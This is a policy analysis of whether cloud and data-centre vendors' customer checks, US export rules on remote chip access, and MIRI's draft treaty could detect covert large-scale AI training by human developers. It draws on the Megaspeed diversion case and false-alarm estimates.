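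Most of this information stays in private files. Sellers have to keep records of the checks, but the new data-centre control does not require them to report routinely to the government on each customer. BIS would normally learn about a customer when somebody applied for a licence, disclosed a violation or answered an inquiry. Egan and Heim's scheme would have had vendors report high-risk customers.

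The rule does create regular reports on some shipments. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for illegal diversion (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). If the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the supplier can send monthly reports instead. These cover the parties, product, quantity and destination, but not what customers train on the chips.

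### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centres that already supply a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Having applied by then is not enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume". WilmerHale infer that BIS probably means anything above 12 million TPP, but a data centre slightly below that level cannot be certain that its volume doesn't count.

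The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products or content, for example in an online shop or on a social network. A data centre can provide computing for such a system without a licence if the system does nothing else and BIS receives a report. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

The exemption works only if someone establishes what the customer is running. Recommender systems and language models are trained on the same chips, and both kinds of training can produce heavy, regular traffic, so a vendor might have to rely largely on what the customer says.

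### Can BIS regulate computing as a service?

BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export because the vendor sends the customer no goods, software or technology. IAPS cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Cloud companies relied on that advice for many years. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers.

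BIS can reply that the new rule regulates the chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and under the regulations a change of use or user can count as a transfer. US-controlled chips remain subject to those regulations after export. BIS has long restricted other equipment based on how it is used, for example in weapons programmes.

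This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, since BIS can refuse to license chips for a data centre whose customers it distrusts. It is weaker for chips already installed, because the only change may be a new tenant. It is weakest for existing customers, since there may be no new transfer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. But even a data centre with a good legal case might comply, because it could lose future supplies of US chips if it ignored the deadline.

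BIS's reading of its 2023 control is also open to dispute. BIS now claims that the control always covered cases where a restricted company was a data centre's main remote user, and it advises companies that broke the control to report themselves. But in July 2026 Freshfields still described data centres abroad as generally free to sell remote access to customers in restricted countries. The National Law Review criticises the new reading as retroactive.

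A company might struggle to get a court to hear a challenge to the rule, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from much of the usual law on judicial review. The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle whether BIS has the power to make such rules in future. For now, some data centre operators may comply while doubting that BIS had that power.

### Whom the rule leaves out

The rule depends on where a customer or its parent is based, not on what it trains. If a foreign data centre rents 100,000 GPUs to a Canadian company that works only for itself, none of those GPUs count towards the 12 million TPP. A covert developer from Canada, Britain or the United States could therefore train a model of any size without triggering this control, unless it worked with or for a restricted company.

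The new control also does not cover data centres inside the United States, even if the customer is Chinese, because chips installed there have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act could change this. It currently defines remote access as a foreign person using a controlled item from somewhere other than the item's location, which could include a Chinese company renting a cluster in Texas. BIS would still have to write a further rule, and that rule would not cover an American customer in the United States.

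These omissions are reasonable in an export rule meant to keep advanced computing from particular countries, but they would be serious gaps in a law against covert training. The rule could still help a little, because foreign data centres now need to identify large customers to find the restricted ones. The resulting records might help a later investigation of a Canadian or British developer, but the rule gives the data centre no reason to report that developer.

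### Duties on vendors in other jurisdictions

The main AI laws in other jurisdictions mostly place duties on companies that develop or offer models. Cloud and data-centre rules mainly cover security and energy.

| Jurisdiction | Main relevant duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Model developer |
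| United Kingdom | Report serious disruptions to cloud services | Cloud vendor, but not about customers' training |
| China | Register certain generative AI services offered to the public | Company offering the service |
| California and New York | Meet safety and incident-reporting duties for the largest models | Model developer |
| Malaysia (planned) | Disclose GPU numbers and electricity use | Data-centre operator |

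A reporting duty on developers would work only for honest ones, because a covert developer would not report. A duty on the vendor is useful because the vendor has its own records and may not want to break the law for a customer.

California came close to creating such a duty in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required operators of very large clusters to identify customers that rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether they intended to train one, keep records, and be able to shut down their work. The checks would have applied to customers of any nationality. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the narrower law that California passed in 2025 places its duties on developers instead.

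Even that bill would not have covered a cluster like Arcee's. Its definition of a computing cluster required a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 50,000 H100s even at their faster 8-bit speed, or over 60 times the threshold in the export rule. Trinity Large's 2,048 B300s could perform about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8 bits, less than a tenth of the bill's minimum.

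President Biden's 2023 AI order used the same figure. It required owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second to report their existence, location and size to the government, whoever their customers were. That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order.

Malaysia's plans are newer and less settled. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning data centres would have to declare the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs they were bringing in. Only GPUs under US export controls would have to be declared, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expected to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The trade ministry was also collecting information about customers, especially Chinese ones. It has not announced any requirement for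 operators to report the size or purpose of a training run.

Malaysian operators previously had no duty to disclose their customers, and confidentiality agreements cover most of them, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research. He added that landlords who house other companies' machines may know little about who ultimately uses them. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that on 1 December the Malaysian trade minister asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, because his own officials did not know which companies these were.

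## Whether vendor checks would find a covert developer

Vendors' current checks would probably not find a covert developer from the United States or an allied country. A careful vendor would have most of the evidence, but no law requires vendors to find out whether a large customer has permission to train, and a careless or complicit vendor would not look.

Renting reduces the staff a covert developer needs, but it leaves an outside company with records of the project. To avoid leaving those records, the developer has to recruit more people, buy the hardware and find a site for it.

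### Staff as witnesses

Employees can expose a project too, so a smaller team has some value for secrecy. On the earlier estimate for 2,000 GPUs, moving from owned hardware to a managed cluster cuts the whole project from about 26 people to 20. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting the project before it ends, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is:

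- with 26 people, 0.98²⁶ ≈ 59 percent
- with 20 people, 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 percent

The vendor might also report the project. If it does so with probability v, the chance that a rented project stays secret is 67 percent × (1 − v), which falls to 59 percent when v is about 11 percent. Above that level, renting makes exposure more likely overall. If each employee had a 5 percent chance of reporting the project, the break-even value of v would be about 26 percent.

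The 2 percent figure is invented, and colleagues on a small team would influence one another. The calculation also leaves out the chip sellers and landlords who could expose a developer with its own hardware. But it suggests that vendor checks could be far from perfect and still cancel the secrecy gained from a smaller team. Under present law, the chance that a vendor would report an American or British customer is probably well below 11 percent, because the vendor has no duty or commercial reason to do so.

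### Four ways to get the computing

| Arrangement | Infrastructure staff | Who knows | What a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large managed cluster, careful vendor | 3–6 | The vendor knows the customer's name, the number of GPUs and the dates, and can recognise training | A reporting duty on vendors and a list of licensed developers |
| Large managed cluster, careless or complicit vendor | 3–6, or more if the service is poor | The vendor holds similar records but ignores or hides them | Evidence from elsewhere, such as chip sales, payments, inspections and whistleblowers |
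| Owned hardware, open-source software | 9–13 | The chip seller, the landlord and any repair contractor each know a part | Records of chip sales and a way to find undeclared clusters |
| Further training of an open model on a small cluster | Almost none | Perhaps a vendor, which has many similar customers | Control over which models developers release openly |

A careful vendor can usually recognise a large training run from its telemetry, even if confidential computing hides the code and data. But training is lawful, so the vendor cannot tell a covert developer from an ordinary start-up. A licensing law would make this much easier, because the vendor could ask every customer above a certain size for a licence or a description of its other work, and compare the description with the telemetry.

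A careless vendor still has records that an inspector could read later, but a complicit vendor might give the inspector false ones. The regulator would then have to start from information the vendor does not control, such as the number of chips its suppliers delivered.

A covert developer would need about $62 million to buy 2,000 H100s, but about $11 million to rent them for three months at $2.50 an hour each. The purchase figure assumes a price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, which comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 such chips are hard to hide and that intelligence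 services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A covert developer that owned 2,000 GPUs would fall in the uncertain range.

Further training of an existing model can take very little compute. Training Trinity Large on another 10 billion tokens takes about 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. At 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, 16 H100s could do that in about 34 hours, and with LoRA the model would fit in their memory. No customer check could sensibly single out such a short rental. The developer would also gain less, because most of the resulting model's ability would come from the original. More ambitious projects, such as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, need far larger clusters and are easier to notice.

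### Megaspeed and other disputed customers

The main public disputes about hidden users concern export controls on chips rather than unlicensed training, but they still show how hard it can be to establish who uses a large cluster.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became an official Nvidia partner in November 2023. US authorities suspect that it helped Chinese companies obtain or use restricted Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on-site, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

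The allegations became public in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed allegedly made the chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. In a letter to the commerce secretary that month, Cotton (2025), a US senator, called the case "yet another case of diversion", although no court or agency had publicly found any diversion.

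Reuters later reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals record $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, including dealings with a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals*, they do not identify the ultimate users, or show that Chinese companies used the machines remotely or that any hardware reached China.

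AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing in Southeast Asia. The figure comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. Corporate filings show that Apex holds a security interest in Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. An investigator could therefore have found a link to Alibaba without telemetry, although the link does not prove that Alibaba used the chips.

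On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, which is not a finding that either had broken the law. As of a week earlier, US authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed-related hardware had left his country. Even proof of remote Chinese use might not settle the case, because BIS and some lawyers disagree about whether the rules at the time prohibited it.

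The delay would be a serious problem for a law against covert training. About two years after the US investigation began, officials had not publicly established who used the machines, whereas Arcee's main training run took 33 days. Officials moving this slowly could punish a covert developer only after it had trained the model.

In a separate case, Singapore has brought criminal charges over the sale of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the authorities acted on an anonymous tip-off, not at another country's request. They arrested three men in February 2025, and prosecutors valued the alleged offences at more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

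The case has since grown to five people and six companies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes 41 charges, so far without a conviction, against a Chinese director whose two companies bought 917 servers in 41 transactions. If each server held eight GPUs, the companies bought about 7,300, more than three times as many as Arcee used.

Other reports are less detailed. The New York Times expects a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 to supply computing to a large Chinese technology company. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions B300 chips discovered in a data centre used by China Telecom, but does not explain who found them or how they got there.

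Government monitoring, a tip-off and journalists revealed the two main cases. As far as the published accounts show, neither began with a cloud company reporting its own customer. This is weak evidence about careful vendors, because a vendor that quietly turned away a suspicious customer would seldom make the news. It is better evidence about vendors that are themselves under suspicion, since the useful information on Megaspeed came from its supplier, corporate filings and leaked documents.

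### False alarms

Even an accurate check would mostly flag innocent customers, because covert developers are rare. Assume that:

- vendors have 1,000 large customers in total, one of which is covert
- the check flags a covert customer 90 percent of the time
- it also flags an innocent customer 5 percent of the time

The expected number of correct alarms is 1 × 0.90 = 0.9, and the expected number of false alarms is 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50, so fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be correct.

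A regulator could probably cope with 51 first inquiries, which would keep one investigator busy for about a year if each took a week. Many could end as soon as the customer produced a licence or explained its work. The false alarms would do much more damage if vendors cut off every customer the check flagged.

A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 2.5 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. That is unlikely, because a lawful customer with an unusual workload might well trigger both.

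The check becomes unmanageable if it covers small clusters. With 100,000 customers instead of 1,000, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms in the search for one covert developer. Limiting the check to larger clusters keeps the workload reasonable, but it also excludes most further training of open models.

### Objections to relying on vendors

A covert developer would tend to choose a vendor that does not carry out checks. Even if vendors with three-quarters of the world's rentable GPUs carried them out, the regulator would catch far fewer than three-quarters of covert developers. This is why Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt similar rules.

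However, a developer that moves to an unregulated vendor might need to hire back some of the operators it had hoped to do without, because few clouds run their clusters well and it would have fewer to choose from. New chips also come from a few suppliers, which can attach conditions to a sale. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Governments could require a similar condition that vendors check training licences, but it would do little about chips that vendors already own.

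Vendors also lose money when they report a paying customer. A one-year contract for 2,048 B200s was worth about $43 million at the August 2025 price. If a fifth of that were profit, a vendor would gain $8.6 million by keeping quiet. If it had a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $43 million ($8.6 million ÷ 0.2), the whole value of the contract, to make silence unprofitable.

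Losing access to chips could be a larger penalty than a fine, as long as the government enforces it. Whether blacklisting Megaspeed will cut off its access is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most come from Taiwan and the listing lacks a special designation for foreign-made goods. According to the article, however, other US rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made, and BIS will now presume that it should refuse Megaspeed a licence. Honest vendors need a different incentive, mainly legal protection when they report a customer in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

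Oversight is easier when a few customers account for most of a provider's revenue. According to CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus, Microsoft provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue, and its two largest customers together provided 77 percent. A regulator could account for most of CoreWeave's business by checking those two customers. The remaining revenue was about $440 million, so a $43 million contract would have been a tenth of it and hard for CoreWeave's managers to overlook. CoreWeave has grown a great deal since then, so the same contract would stand out less now.

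A vendor that depends on one customer for most of its income may also be less willing to report that customer, and has a strong reason not to ask it awkward questions. Large prepayments increase the dependence, although the person who told Reuters about Apex's payment said such arrangements are common.

The hardest objection to answer is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. Training Trinity Large would take 1,000 H100s about 38 days at the speed assumed earlier. If the trend continued, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with 333 H100s after one year, 111 after two and 12 after four.

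Vendor checks could still find a developer trying to match the strongest models, because leading developers tend to use greater efficiency to train better models, not to rent fewer chips. As efficiency improves, the checks would become less useful for finding a developer who wants to reach only a fixed level of ability. To keep finding such developers, a regulator would have to cut its size threshold by two-thirds every year, which would bring in more innocent customers and cause more false alarms.

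### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would replace most of the vendor's judgement with government inspection. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and keeps nearly all AI chips under supervision.

| | US rule of November 2026 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Companies based in China and certain other countries | Everyone in the participating countries |
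| Cluster threshold | 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s | About 253,000 TPP, or 16 H100s |
| What needs permission | Supplying chips to a data centre that gives these companies access above the threshold | Any training run above 10²² FLOP |
| Who checks | Chip sellers and data centres | US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Maximum training run | None | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |

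Any cluster above the threshold would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The threshold also includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A single node of eight B200s would exceed both limits.

The customer could rent such a cluster without approval, but would need written approval from both the US and Chinese inspectors before starting any run above 10²² FLOP. The customer's government would first have to report the planned run, including all the code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Training Trinity Large, at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal even if the customer cooperated fully.

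Together, the two thresholds would let a group carry out a small run without supervision but make a prohibited one impractically slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently in 8-bit arithmetic would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The agreement would make the biggest difference when the vendor is complicit. Each country would have to register its clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would visit the site themselves, so a vendor could no longer protect a customer just by keeping quiet and would have to keep the whole cluster off the register. The regulator would then have to find undeclared chips, as it would with a developer that owns its machines.

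The agreement would do less about further training on small clusters. The 34-hour example on 16 H100s uses less than a tenth of the computation that would require approval, and the cluster would be just small enough to remain outside a declared facility. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better training methods, because efficiency gains would make such clusters steadily more useful.

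This level of control has large drawbacks, some of which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and a government could abuse its power over computing. American and Chinese companies would have to let inspectors from the other country examine their training code. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. A narrower law could require vendors to report only their largest customers and leave the code private, but it would still depend on vendors' honesty.
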